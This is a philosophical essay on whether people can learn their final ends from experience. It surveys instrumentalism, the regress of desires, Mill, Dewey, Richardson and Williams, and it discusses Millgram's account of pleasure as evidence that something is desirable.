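# Can an agent learn what it values from experience? Practical induction and genuinely new situations

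## What it would mean to learn what to want

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. Much of it concerns means, such as which train to catch, how to save for a house, or whether to accept a treatment. Philosophers disagree about whether people can also reason about ends, the things they pursue for their own sake. Some hold that people simply find themselves with desires, and that reasoning only helps to satisfy them. Others hold that people can learn from experience what is worth wanting, much as they learn what the world is like.

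Alasdair MacIntyre (1981), in *The Nature of the Virtues*, describes a clever seven-year-old who doesn't much want to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child fifty cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another fifty cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is hard but possible. The child therefore plays to win, but as long as candy is the only attraction, the child has every reason to cheat whenever cheating will work. MacIntyre hopes that the child will in time come to care about what chess itself offers, such as a special kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and that cheating would then defeat the child's own purpose.

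The child may always have wanted something like fun and discovered that chess supplies it, which makes chess a new means to an old end. Or the child may now want something new, to play chess well, for its own sake. Whether the child still wants to cheat is only weak evidence for choosing between these descriptions. A child who no longer cares to cheat is no longer playing just for candy, but the old end might have been the thrill of solving a hard problem unaided, which cheating would also spoil.

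The same ambiguity appears in adult life. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Elijah Millgram (1993) describes an acquaintance, Michelle, who looked after plants in offices. She nursed an almost leafless tree back to health to save the cost of replacing it, found the work thrilling, and resolved that her next job would involve caring for living things. She may have found a new source of pleasure or a new thing to care about. Millgram points out that by her own account she wants to tend trees, not to get pleasure by tending them. Her account is some evidence that she found a new thing to care about, though people are not always good judges of their own motives.

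Anyone who prefers the "old end" description can nearly always keep it. Millgram imagines someone who wants a blender and, after some thought, decides on a food processor instead. A food processor is not a means of getting a blender, so the end seems to have changed, but one could say the person really wanted a flashy appliance for the counter all along. If the person then drops the food processor in favour of some expensive spices, one could say the real desire was for excitement in the kitchen. Each redescription preserves the supposed old end but makes it vaguer.

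### The terms of the dispute

R. Jay Wallace and Benjamin Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, contrast practical reasoning with theoretical reasoning. In theoretical reasoning, we weigh evidence for and against a claim and form beliefs. In practical reasoning, we weigh considerations for and against an action and, when the reasoning succeeds, form an intention or, on some accounts, act. Someone reasons theoretically when she works out from a timetable that the last bus leaves at 11:00, and practically when she then decides to leave the party at 10:45.

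Induction is inference from particular cases to a generalisation. For example, if the bus was late on each of the last ten Fridays, we can infer that it tends to be late on Fridays. This inference is defeasible, which means that it is good as it stands but a further consideration can overturn it, such as the news that the roadworks behind the delays finished on Thursday. By contrast, no extra premise can make a valid deduction invalid. Everyday practical inferences are also defeasible. It can be sensible to leave a gathering at a quarter to eleven, but no longer sensible if another guest faints.

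Instrumentalism is the view that practical reasoning only finds means to ends, and that the ends come from desires people do not reach by reasoning. As Christoph Fehige puts it in *Instrumentalism* (2001), the choice of means "can be more or less rational, but our ends themselves can't".

### Why instrumentalism is hard to resist

Instrumentalism does not imply that people are selfish, or that they should act on their strongest urge. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his 1739 *Treatise*, David Hume allowed that a desire can be unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Someone who longs for a fruit because she thinks it delicious will stop longing for it once she learns that it is not. Even then, Hume added, the fault lies in the judgement and not in the desire. Later instrumentalists also let a person's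 desires check one another. In an example from Wallace and Kiesewetter, a wish for leisure may have to give way to professional ambitions that matter more to the same person.

A desire can be more than an urge. Fehige proposes, as a first approximation, that something is dear to a person if she would be pleased on fully picturing it to herself. A plumber concentrating on a dripping tap is not thinking about his children, but they are still dear to him. On this account, to act rationally is to look after what is dear to one as best one can. This version of instrumentalism is attractive, and anyone who wants to reject instrumentalism should consider it.

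*Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, the doctoral dissertation in which Millgram attacked instrumentalism, begins by granting the appeal of instrumentalism, since it is hard to see what could support doing something except that it serves a goal the person already has. It also seems that such support has to end somewhere. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume describes a man who exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, the man can give no reason and needs none. Hume argues that one thing cannot be desirable for the sake of another forever, so something must be desirable on its own account, because it agrees with human feeling.

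A further argument is that facts seem to motivate people only if they already want something. Reasoning can show that one thing causes another, but as Hume observed, nobody will care about the connection if they are indifferent to both. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. If he had no such concerns, the total wouldn't matter to him.

A more recent argument for the same point relies on what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so a person who finds the world otherwise is under pressure to give the belief up. An intention is supposed to be carried out, which means changing the world to fit it. Wallace and Kiesewetter give the example of someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday. She does not drop the plan when she notices that she has not yet been shopping; when Wednesday comes, she goes. If desires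 resemble intentions in this respect, it is hard to see how experience could correct one, because experience corrects a belief by showing it to be false, and a desire cannot be false.

Instrumentalism also appeals because it seems to need only people who want things and causes and effects, not values out in the world against which to check people's ends. But as Wallace and Kiesewetter note, the rule that one should take the necessary means to one's ends is itself a standard, and it applies to people whether or not they care to follow it. A philosopher who admits no standards beyond what people happen to want has no obvious grounds for accepting that one. *Practical Nihilism* reports Christine Korsgaard's argument that instrumentalists must either accept more norms or give up the one they have. Still, this objection doesn't explain how a fact could move someone when it bears on nothing they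 want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* remarks that instrumentalism remains the default view in contemporary philosophy despite many attempted refutations, and this gap may be part of the reason.

### The regress of desires

Hume's observation that reasons must stop somewhere also makes trouble for instrumentalists. Millgram opens his 1993 paper with the problem, which goes in steps:

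1. A person has a desire and asks what justifies it.
2. If all practical justification starts from desires, only a further desire can justify it.
3. The same question then arises about the further desire, and about whatever desire stands behind that one.
4. So the chain goes round in a circle, or never ends, or stops at a desire that nothing justifies.

Desires linked by Hume's means-end reasoning can easily form a circle. A man exercises to stay healthy, wants health so that he can work, works for the money, and wants the money to pay for his gym. Each desire has another behind it, yet he has no reason to go round the circle at all. An endless chain of desires is no better, since he would never reach the one that was supposed to support the rest. The remaining option is a chain that stops at a desire with no justification. But as far as reasons go, such a desire is on a par with a whim,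 and means-end reasoning only passes along whatever authority its starting points have, so if they have none, its conclusions have none either.

Hume was content to stop asking for reasons at the hatred of pain. Stopping there looks easy because hardly anyone thinks that hatred needs defending, but other desires are harder to accept without a reason. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram brings up a small child who strongly prefers to throw her food. A sensible parent does not conclude that there is a good reason to throw it. An instrumentalist can fairly reply that the parent is thinking of other desires, including ones the child will have later. But we can ask for reasons for those desires too, so the regress continues.

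Beliefs face a regress of the same form, and few people worry about it. Millgram's example is the belief that there is milk in the refrigerator. Someone who opens the door and looks does not infer this belief from other beliefs. The chain of justification ends there, but the stopping point is not arbitrary, and it can be corrected if the carton turns out to be empty. The practical regress is therefore open to attack at step 2, which assumes that only a desire can support a desire. If experience could support desires in something like the way looking supports beliefs, the chain could end in something other than a whim. The argument from direction of fit is a reason to doubt that experience could do this.

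### Change, reasoning and need

Three questions here are easily confused. One is the psychological question of whether people's ends change through experience. They appear to, and an instrumentalist need not deny it. Hume could have explained the child's new interest in chess as human sentiment attaching to a new object.

A change of this kind can be a piece of reasoning only if it comes about in a legitimate way. Fehige mentions a drug that makes a person enthusiastic about some prospect. Someone who came to care about stamps that way would have a new interest, but she would not have reasoned her way to it. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Agnes Callard (2017) borrows Joseph Raz's criterion that a change is a person's own work when she makes it in response to what she takes to be reasons. A man who stops eating meat because the shops have run out has merely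 undergone a change. Callard's decision to give up vegetarianism after visiting relatives in Hungary was her own work, because she made it after concluding that refusing their cooking made her a bad guest.

It was also what an instrumentalist would expect, because she already valued hospitality and eating meat served it. An opponent of instrumentalism needs a reasoned change that results in a new end, and Callard explains why these two requirements seem to conflict. If a person's present values guide the change, what she acquires looks like a means to something she already valued, and if they don't, the change looks like something that happened to her. Callard thinks that people manage both at once, and that students of the humanities do it all the time, but anyone who says so has to explain how.

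The remaining question is whether an agent could do without this kind of reasoning, which might be legitimate but unnecessary. A creature whose desires covered every situation it would ever meet could live well by choosing only the means to satisfy them. And even if an agent needed to revise its ends, the revision would not have to be rational, just as people need sleep but don't fall asleep by inference. *Practical Induction* (1997), by Elijah Millgram, argues that people learn what matters from experience. Andrei Buckareff's review of the book, *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, makes clear that Millgram defends the legitimacy of such learning separately from its indispensability.

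### Genuine novelty

The question of necessity is more pressing if people often find themselves in situations that their desires do not cover. A situation can be unfamiliar without being one of these. A woman who likes stout sees a brand she has never tried. She does not know how it tastes, but she knows what she wants from a stout and what she is willing to pay for one. Once she has tried a pint, she can judge it by the ends she already had.

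A person taking up a new line of work may have to learn to like it. Callard entered a doctoral programme in Classics in her early twenties. She thinks that, if asked what she hoped to get out of it, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life, because reading and translating ancient texts offered a fulfilment unlike any she had known. She was working to come to like Classics, rather than sampling it like a flavour of ice cream, and only gradually, over thousands of pages of translation, began to see what was good about it. MacIntyre thinks every newcomer to a serious practice is in this position. A listener who will not admit that she cannot yet judge music correctly will never learn to hear Bartók's last quartets, let alone enjoy them.

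Sometimes the newcomer's standards turn out to be wrong. Millgram recalls in the interview that he went into philosophy to establish results, expecting solved problems to stay solved. He came to think that philosophy has no such results, and that people who publish solutions are giving others something to take apart. His career was a failure by his original standard, but he had discovered by trying it that building solutions and taking them apart were both enormously rewarding.

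A situation is genuinely novel when none of the agent's existing ends, however general, gives usable guidance in it. The definition says "however general" because, as with the blender, one can always name an end broad enough to cover Classics or philosophy, and happiness will cover almost anything. But Millgram calls happiness a "dummy goal" because nobody can choose means to it before settling what it would consist in, which the newcomer does not know.

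Few real situations fully meet this definition. Someone starting an unfamiliar job still wants to be paid, to avoid boredom, and to have her colleagues think well of her. She may be able to decide from those ends whether to stay until spring, but they help much less in deciding which parts of the work deserve her care or whether she has done a good day's work. An instrumentalist can accept this and still hold that such gaps are small, or that they close as she learns more facts. An opponent has to show that some gaps remain however many facts she learns, and that an agent who could reason only about means to her existing ends could not fill them.

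## From Mill to Williams: earlier accounts of how ends can be revised

### Mill's competent judges

Someone who cannot tell from her own ends whether an unfamiliar job deserves her care could ask people who have done it. John Stuart Mill, who held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, made such advice the test of what is desirable. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he wrote that if almost everyone who has experienced two pleasures decidedly prefers one, that one is more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought there was nobody else to ask, since even to learn which of two pains is sharper, we have to ask people who have felt both.

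The test deals with a problem for simple forms of instrumentalism. People can be disappointed when they get what they wanted, or delighted by something they never wanted. In *Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2000), Millgram points out that a theory that only matches means to desires cannot account for such mistakes and offers no way to choose between competing desires. Mill's judges make both possible. A student who wants to give up her degree for a life of parties may be wrong if most people who have tried both would rather study.

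Mill also argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. Critics have long objected that the comparison rests on a pun, since "visible" means "can be seen" while "desirable" means "worth desiring". Millgram defends Mill by arguing that, for an instrumentalist, "desirable" can only mean "desired" once the regress of desires has stopped. The argument is then valid but almost empty, and the substantive claim is the assumption that all practical reasoning is about means, which Mill seems to have inherited from his father.

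So part of Mill's account is empirical and part is not. We have to find out which pleasures experienced people prefer. Mill expected the answer to change, because he thought education would produce generations who preferred the general happiness to their own. Millgram reads him as counting those generations' preferences too, which has the odd result that utilitarianism could be false if an asteroid ended human history early. But Mill had to assume that the majority's preference determines what is worth having, because no survey of preferences could show that it does.

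It is also unclear whether Mill's judges learn anything. On Millgram's reading, they are infallible in the way a final court is, because their preference makes one pleasure better than the other. They are unlike a witness, who can be wrong about what happened and so can find out. Millgram compares the judges to a black box. Experiences go in and preferences come out, but Mill doesn't explain what happens in between, which could be learning or something closer to Fehige's drug.

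In *On Liberty*, Mill warned that other people's experience may be an unsuitable guide for someone of unusual character. He also wanted people to conduct "experiments of living", and Millgram suspects that one of his reasons was the need for competent judges, since nobody can compare the better option with the worse unless some people try the worse one.

### Dewey: ends as hypotheses

John Dewey, the American pragmatist, took the idea of an experiment more literally. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he treated the judgement that something is worth pursuing as a hypothesis about what will follow if we pursue it and how we will value the results. Elizabeth Anderson summarises the hypothesis as "try it, you'll like it" in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*.

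Dewey distinguished prizing from appraising. To prize something is to like it or be drawn to it, as when a child shouts "goody!" at an ice cream. To appraise it is to ask whether one ought to prize it. People usually start asking this only when a habit gets them into trouble.

Anderson gives the example of a woman who eats ice cream without thinking about it until it starts giving her stomach aches. She first works out what the problem is, tracing the aches to lactose. She then thinks of solutions, such as giving up ice cream, taking pills, or buying a lactose-free kind, and imagines living with each. The pills would be a nuisance, so she settles on lactose-free ice cream. Eating it is now what Dewey called an end-in-view, a goal she has adopted after thinking about it. She tests her judgement by trying the ice cream. If it tastes horrible or the aches continue, she must look for another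 solution or reconsider what the problem was.

An instrumentalist can accept this. The woman wanted something that tasted good and didn't hurt, and she found it. Dewey replied that people do not have complete ends before they look into the means. In another of Anderson's examples, a walker on her way to a lake comes to a ditch. The only log that would reach across is narrow, her balance is bad, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. Once she has worked out how to get to the lake, she no longer wants to go. The instrumentalist can answer that she wanted all along not to be hurt. Dewey conceded that deliberation always comes to rest somewhere on "the brute act of holding something dear", but he thought that a person can later examine what she now holds fixed.

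The instrumentalist would find it harder to account for a case where acting on a judgement turns up something the person had no prior interest in. Suppose the woman dislikes every brand she tries, starts making sorbet at home, and finds that she loves making it. On Dewey's method, she should carry on, notice what else comes of it, and see whether the liking lasts. But the liking came first, and on Dewey's view a fresh prizing involves no thought. An instrumentalist could say that she acquired a new desire and then reasoned about how to satisfy it. To resist this, Dewey needs a reason to treat her liking as evidence that making sorbet is worth doing.

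Anderson has tried to provide one. Anderson explains that a novice and a connoisseur may like the same thing, but the connoisseur can say what she likes about it. She also has enough experience to be confident that no further feature of it would put her off, whereas the novice's liking has not yet been tested in this way.

In a 1991 paper on Mill and experiments in living, Anderson applied this way of thinking to a whole life. Mill's father had brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about, and realised that he would not. Anderson treats his subsequent depression, and his recovery through poetry, as an experiment whose result counted against Bentham's account of a good life. In a 2004 paper on value judgements in science, she argued more generally that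 emotional experience can be evidence for or against value judgements, since people sometimes get what they valued and find it hollow. Researchers who start from their values can therefore discover that those values were wrong, as long as they do not design the inquiry to allow only one answer.

Mill's breakdown is good evidence that something was wrong with his plans, but weaker evidence about what was wrong. He may simply have been overworked. He also never stopped believing that happiness is the end of life, so an instrumentalist can say he learned only that political reform was a poor means to it.

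### Making a vague end definite

If happiness stayed fixed while so much else in Mill's life changed, that may be because it is too vague an end to rule much out. Some philosophers think that much of practical reasoning consists in making vague ends definite. Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins argued for this in the 1960s and 1970s, and Henry Richardson, who calls the process specification, worked it into a detailed theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994).

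Suppose two friends want a good evening. As with happiness, they cannot look for means to it until they decide what a good evening would be. They consider a film and realise that they would rather talk. A restaurant would let them talk, but one of them has sat in meetings all day, so they end up walking along the river. The taxi they take to the river is a means to the walk, but the walk is not a means to a good evening in the same sense, because it is what their good evening consists of.

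The philosopher Candace Vogler makes parts of this kind central to her account of reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people almost always have one kind of reason for what they do, namely that it is a step towards finishing a larger action or a part of that action. Once the salad is made, there is no such reason to go on chopping nuts. But this assumes that the person knows what would complete the action, and the two friends had to decide that for themselves.

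Two friends who want a good evening together could take a walk or play cards, and it is not obvious what makes one specification of that end better than another. Wiggins relied on the person's sense of what matters most in the situation, and did not think a rule could replace it. Richardson's standard was coherence, meaning that a good specification fits with the person's other ends and helps to make sense of them. A walk would get the friend who is tired out of her chair, and it is cheap, which helps if they are both saving money. Coherence gives people a way to criticise their choices, but it also favours the familiar. Two people who take the same walk every Friday and want little else have coherent ends, but may be missing a great deal.

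Whether specification can produce a wholly new end depends on how strictly we define "specification". In Richardson's strict sense, anything that satisfies the specified end also satisfies the original one, so the friends are still pursuing their old end. They might come to love the walk for its own sake, and go out in the rain on evenings that are not good by anyone's standards. Specification explains how they found the walk, but not why it would be reasonable to keep caring about it when it no longer makes for a good evening. Richardson also allows people to revise their ends, but the standard is still coherence, mostly with the ends they already have.

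### Williams on reasons and motives

Bernard Williams accepted much of this but still concluded that a person's reasons depend on what already moves her. In *Internal and external reasons*, first published in 1979, he used the term "motivational set" for everything a person can deliberate from. The set includes desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, none of which has to be selfish. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her motivational set could lead her to be motivated to do it. Philosophers call this view internalism. An external reason would be one that holds whatever the person's motives.

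Sound deliberation does not rely on false beliefs. Williams considered a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks the petrol in front of him is gin. If he drank it, his desire and belief would explain why, but Williams denied that he has a reason to drink it. A person can also have a reason she doesn't know about because she has missed a fact that bears on something she wants.

Williams described deliberation as much more than a search for means. People also work out how to fit two aims into one day, which aim matters more when they can't have both, and what would make for an entertaining evening. When they picture a prospect in detail, they may lose their desire for it or find that they have a new desire. Williams expected a person's motives to change as she deliberates, so he could accept many of the changes that Dewey and Richardson describe.

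Williams rejected the kind of claim that Owen Wingrave's family makes in a Henry James story. They insist that Owen has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivational set would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. Williams argued that if the family tradition is a reason for Owen, he must be able to act on it, and it would then help to explain his enlisting. But only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does intentionally, so he would have to acquire a new motive. He would also have to acquire it by deliberating correctly, since a motive he got from being shouted at would not show that his family was right. Correct deliberation, however, has to start from a motive he already has. If one of his motives would lead him to enlist, he had an internal reason all along, and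 if none would, he cannot reach the new motive by deliberating.

The conclusion is unwelcome in ethics. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero recalls Williams's example of a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive that would lead him, through sound deliberation, to treat her better. If Williams is right, there is no reason for the man to be nice to her.

Philosophers disagree about whether Williams's argument works, and even about what it is. On the usual reading, which Stephen Finlay and Mark Schroeder set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), a person has a reason only if she could be motivated by it, and motivation requires a desire. But "could" is ambiguous. If it only means that she would be motivated if she were more virtuous, it does not follow that she has any relevant desire now. If it means that her present psychology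 could move her, the first premise already assumes what Williams wants to prove.

Finlay (2009) thinks this argument is too weak to be the one Williams meant. In Finlay's interpretation, Williams defines a reason for an action as something that would explain why a person was motivated to do it, if she deliberated soundly and was neither mistaken nor ignorant. Nothing could explain her motivation independently of her desires and dispositions, so there are no external reasons. This is a better argument, but an opponent can reject the definition. Finlay and Schroeder suggest that a reason might instead explain why the action is a good thing to do.

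### Reasons that only experience could reveal

Both readings leave out experience as a way of acquiring motives, distinct from deliberation and pressure from other people. People form beliefs by looking, without inferring them from earlier beliefs, and Millgram argued in a 1996 paper on Williams that experience can give them reasons for action in a similar way. Finlay and Schroeder report his suggestion that an unexpected pleasure can reveal a reason that did not depend on the person's earlier desires and dispositions. Michelle's thrill at nursing the office tree would be an example.

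The same paper attacked the requirement that people must be able to act on their reasons. Robertson (2019), in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, discusses Millgram's case of Archie, who is so insensitive that he makes things worse for people in mourning, and so has a reason to stay away from a funeral. But if he were sensitive enough to appreciate this, he would be sensitive enough to go. So he seems to have a reason he cannot act on.

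One reply is that Archie has no such reason, since he cannot act on it. Robertson, who is on Williams's side, does not think this is entirely adequate. A more natural reply is that Archie could act on the reason without appreciating it himself. He knows that his life is going badly and presumably wants it to go better, so he could take a friend's advice to send flowers instead. Williams himself allowed that people sometimes act because someone they trust tells them there is a reason, without knowing what it is. His case shows at most that there are reasons a person cannot appreciate by deliberating, not that experience would reveal them.

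The comparison with perception bears more directly on that question, and Julia Markovits has responded to it on behalf of internalism. As Brunero explains, she accepts that sense experience gives people reasons for belief that do not depend on what they already believe, but she denies that anything plays the same role for action. Anything that did would have to involve ends that are uncontroversial and that people rarely adopt by mistake, and she thinks there are no such ends.

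This seems too demanding. If a fallible look into the refrigerator can support a belief, it is not clear why a fallible liking could not support an end. Brunero also doubts that reasons for belief depend as heavily on existing beliefs as Markovits supposes. A doctor who never asked about allergies still had reason to believe that the drug would harm her patient, because she could have obtained the evidence by asking. An opponent of Williams could add that some reasons for action may come from experiences that a person could easily have had but hasn't.

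Another defence relies on Williams's broad list of motives. It holds that Michelle must already have been disposed to enjoy looking after living things, or the tree would not have moved her, so she had an internal reason before she touched it but didn't know it. This is hard to refute, but it proves too much. If a disposition to be moved by an experience always counts as a motive, then everything a person could come to care about was among her motives from the start, including stamps if the drug could make her care about them.

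Williams's own account was narrower than this. He thought that an unknown fact gives a person a reason only if its relevance to what she does is "fairly close and immediate", and he allowed that imagination can produce new desires. His account can therefore accommodate Michelle if she could have discovered that she would love the work by picturing it vividly enough. If she had to do the work to find out, his opponents still have to show that the experience taught her something and did not merely change her. Millgram proposed that pleasure serves as evidence.

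### A job nobody has done

Suppose that in 1995 a newspaper asks an editor to run its first website. Mill would have her consult people who have tried both kinds of work, but nobody has. She could ask other editors and programmers, but each would know only part of the job.

Dewey would tell her to take the post and see how she values the results. That is sensible advice, but she would still not know which of her reactions to trust. In the first month, broken links bore her, and the emails that readers send at midnight oddly excite her. The emails are a distraction from the work by the standards she learned in print, but they might also be the best thing about it.

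She could try to specify her old end of doing good journalism. On a website this might mean publishing faster, correcting mistakes in public, or talking with readers. Her other ends all come from print, so the most coherent choice may be to make the site as much like the newspaper as possible, which would keep her from finding out what else the site could be.

On Williams's view, she has a reason to care about the readers' emails if sound deliberation from her present motives would lead her to care about them. Perhaps it would, since she has always wanted people to read what she publishes. But if she would come to care only by answering them for a year, Williams gives her no way to tell whether she has discovered something worth doing or has just got used to the job.

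## 1993 to 2005: Pleasure as evidence, and whether we can want things at will

If the newspaper editor's enjoyment of her readers' emails were evidence that they deserve her time, it could help her tell whether she has discovered something she values or just formed a habit. Millgram defends the view that enjoyment is such evidence in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*. His two main cases are Michelle, who revived the office tree, and a New York waitress he calls Pat.

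### A tree and a string of waitressing jobs

As Millgram tells it, Michelle learned by working on the tree that bringing a tree back to life was pleasant, though expected pleasure was not her reason for starting. She then learned that it was pleasant because it was a challenge, which let her generalise from one tree to other living things that need skill and perseverance.

One tree is a small sample, so Michelle could be wrong about what she liked. She might have been just as happy repairing clocks if she liked the challenge, or growing plants that never gave any trouble if she liked the green leaves. But she could find out by trying these, and correct her conclusion as she could any other generalisation from a few cases.

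Pat wanted to be a dancer and waited tables to support herself. She started each job with enthusiasm, but soon found things to hate about it, fought with the boss and got fired. The jobs got shorter, and she could no longer pay her rent or run her errands. She noticed that she was crying all the time and concluded that she must be doing something wrong, but it took her a long time to see what it was. Eventually she realised that other things in her life were going well and easily. On the first day of yet another job, she quit before taking an order. She then worked for an architect and danced in the evenings.

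Pat says she chose to avoid waitressing, which was making her miserable. She rejects the description that she wanted to stop being miserable and gave up waitressing to do it. The difference would matter if a doctor had offered her a drug that let her wait tables cheerfully. The drug would have solved the problem if misery was all that was wrong with the job, but it would have hidden any deeper problem that was causing the misery.

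Pat may have been wrong about the cause, since people who are depressed for other reasons also cry, quarrel and fall behind with the rent. The best evidence for her conclusion is that some things were still going well. If she had simply been depressed, those would probably have gone badly too.

Millgram classes pleasure as a feeling, not a sensation. People are always aware of their sensations, but they can have a feeling without noticing it, as when a man is depressed and doesn't realise it. Millgram's central case of pleasure is work that goes well and holds one's attention, so that one can do even a hard task without having to force oneself. His central case of displeasure is work in which every step is a struggle and simple tasks become impossible.

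### What a person who wants something is committed to

Millgram introduces his account by claiming that wanting something commits a person to its being desirable, just as believing something commits a person to its being true. If a man says he wants to move to the coast but keeps insisting that the move would do no one any good and would bring him only disappointment and regret, it becomes hard to believe that he wants to move.

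The claim allows for altruism, because the good that the man sees in moving need not be good for him. It also allows him to want something in one respect while thinking it a bad idea overall, as many smokers do.

If the claim is right, it weakens the argument from direction of fit, which relied on the idea that a desire cannot be false. If wanting to live on the coast involves taking life there to be desirable, a miserable winter there can show that this was a mistake. An instrumentalist will reply that the man cannot have been mistaken, because there is no fact about what is desirable. On this view, he merely had a desire in June and lost it in January.

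Some people seem to want things in which they see nothing good. Holton and Berridge say in *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (2014) that addicts may regard their drug as nasty, damaging and worthless in every respect and still want it intensely. Millgram knew that some philosophers doubted his claim, and he answered in a note that it only introduces his account of pleasure, which does not depend on it. He is right, because pleasure could be evidence that something is desirable even if people also want things they think worthless. But his later argument that people cannot want things at will relies on a similar claim, and the addicts are harder to dismiss as an objection to that argument.

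### From the refrigerator to the tree

Nobody can check a belief by stepping outside all her beliefs and comparing it with the world. In practice she checks it against other beliefs, including new ones that she gets by looking. Millgram thinks that desires work in a similar way, and he builds the comparison on his example of the milk:

1. A man believes that there is milk in the refrigerator, so he expects to find a carton if he looks.
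2. He looks and sees one. Millgram calls the uninferred belief he now has "rock-bottom".
3. If someone asks how he knows, he has no premises to fall back on. He says that he just looked, and if he pays attention to his state of mind, he finds a feeling of conviction.
4. Michelle wants to look after trees, so she expects that when she does it she will not be horribly disappointed.
5. She looks after one and enjoys it. She doesn't infer from anything else that the work is desirable. On Millgram's account, her enjoyment is itself the judgement that what she is doing is desirable.

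A rock-bottom belief can still depend on what a person knows. Someone who had never seen a milk carton could open the same door without coming to believe there was milk inside. Millgram can allow for educated tastes in the same way, since a person's pleasure in a painting may depend on knowing its merits even though she does not infer from them that she is enjoying it.

Rock-bottom beliefs can also be wrong, and pickpockets and magicians exploit this. Pleasure can be wrong too. Millgram's example is the drug addict, and Pat's enthusiasm at the start of each job is another, since she enjoyed the first days but later experience overturned that judgement. Pleasure isn't the only evidence either. People believe that the earth goes round the sun although it doesn't look that way, and someone can similarly support a policy for good reasons while expecting to see only its unfortunate side effects.

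This is Millgram's answer to the regress of desires, which depends on the assumption that only a desire can justify a desire. Michelle's reason for wanting to look after trees is that she found it worth doing when she did it. Her reasons end there, just as the man's reasons for believing there is milk end with his having looked. She made her judgement in response to the work, and further work could change her mind, so it is not a whim.

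The same answer helps with vague ends. Some philosophers doubt that a person can reason her way from a vague end to a definite one, since the idea of an entertaining evening doesn't settle which evenings would be entertaining. Millgram considers going to see Mummenschanz, a mime troupe that he has heard imitates inanimate objects. The description doesn't help him decide, but he can buy a ticket and find out, or ask a friend who has been. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he suggests an easier way to test large ambitions, which is to start with the parts most likely to disappoint. For example, someone who dreams of owning a restaurant could spend a few weekends washing dishes in one.

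### Is enjoyment a witness or a judge?

The analogy with looking has a weak point. If the man doubts his eyes, he can pick up the carton or ask his wife. We can also explain well how light reflected from a carton makes people believe it is there. It is less clear what would make Michelle's enjoyment a response to the value of tending trees. An instrumentalist can say that she enjoyed the work and that her enjoyment made it worth doing for her. On that view, her enjoyment is not evidence of anything. It works like the preference of Mill's experienced judges, which determines which pleasure is better and so cannot be mistaken.

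Millgram could answer that people treat their enjoyment as something that can be mistaken. A man who loves his first week in a new job will often wait before telling his friends he has found his vocation. The instrumentalist can also explain this caution, because the man may doubt only that the enjoyment will last. To separate the two accounts, we need an enjoyment that lasts and is still a mistake. Someone might enjoy gossip all her life and decide at seventy that it was never worth the time. If she could be right, enjoyment does not settle what is worth doing. But she may be judging gossip by other things she cares about, such as her friends' trust, in which case her example shows only that one desire can count against another.

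Another difficulty comes from the rival view, held for example by Chris Heathwood, that we should understand pleasure in terms of desire. On a simple version of this view, to enjoy the taste of coffee is to want that taste while one has it. Pleasure could then not end the regress, since it would only add another desire to the chain. Millgram reverses the order. He thinks that a desire is partly an expectation that its object will prove desirable, and that pleasure is one way of finding out whether it is. Experiments that try to separate liking from wanting bear on which view is right.

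### Why pleasure is not the goal

Hedonists hold that pleasure is what people ultimately pursue, or what they ought to pursue. They can point out that good decisions tend to make life more pleasant. When Millgram orders Korean scallion pancakes instead of another plate of marinated tofu, he will probably enjoy his dinner more. Hedonists infer that the pleasure must have been his goal.

Millgram thinks this inference is a mistake, and he compares it to a similar mistake about belief. People who investigate a question want to know the answer. They usually end up with more and firmer beliefs, but it doesn't follow that they were after the feeling of conviction, which was a guide to whether they had found the answer. Michelle likewise used her pleasure as a guide to whether looking after trees was worth doing. If pleasure had been all she wanted, Millgram says, she would not have genuinely cared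 about the trees.

Millgram then asks what it would be like to pursue conviction for its own sake. Suppose a man discovers that he can't help believing well-groomed, sincere-sounding young men with attaché cases. He could acquire many convictions by meeting as many of these men as possible, whatever they were selling. But once he knew why he was doing it, he would find it hard to stay convinced. Millgram thinks that deliberately pursuing pleasure fails in a similar way. If a person seeks out situations where she thinks her enjoyment has nothing to do with whether anything is desirable, the enjoyment comes to seem hollow and soon stops. This may partly explain why people who aim only to enjoy themselves often fail.

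The claim about hollowness is doubtful for simple pleasures. Most people know that sweets are bad for them but still enjoy eating them. Millgram could say that the taste itself is desirable, so their pleasure is not a mistake. But then it is hard to think of a simple pleasure that would be a mistake, and the comparison with the salesmen adds little to his argument.

His example of friendship is more convincing. Time with a friend is mostly pleasant, and if it stopped being pleasant, the friendship would probably end. A hedonist could take this as proof that the friend was a means to pleasure, but a person who stops enjoying evenings with an old friend will usually start by wondering what has gone wrong between them. Someone who only wanted pleasant evenings would have no reason to wonder, unless the answer helped to make the evenings pleasant again.

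The argument also applies to utilitarians who want as much pleasure as possible for everyone. If pleasure is an estimate that something is desirable, they are trying to increase the number and strength of favourable estimates, which is an odd thing to want. A utilitarian will deny that pleasure is an estimate, so this part of the argument follows from Millgram's account and cannot be used to establish it.

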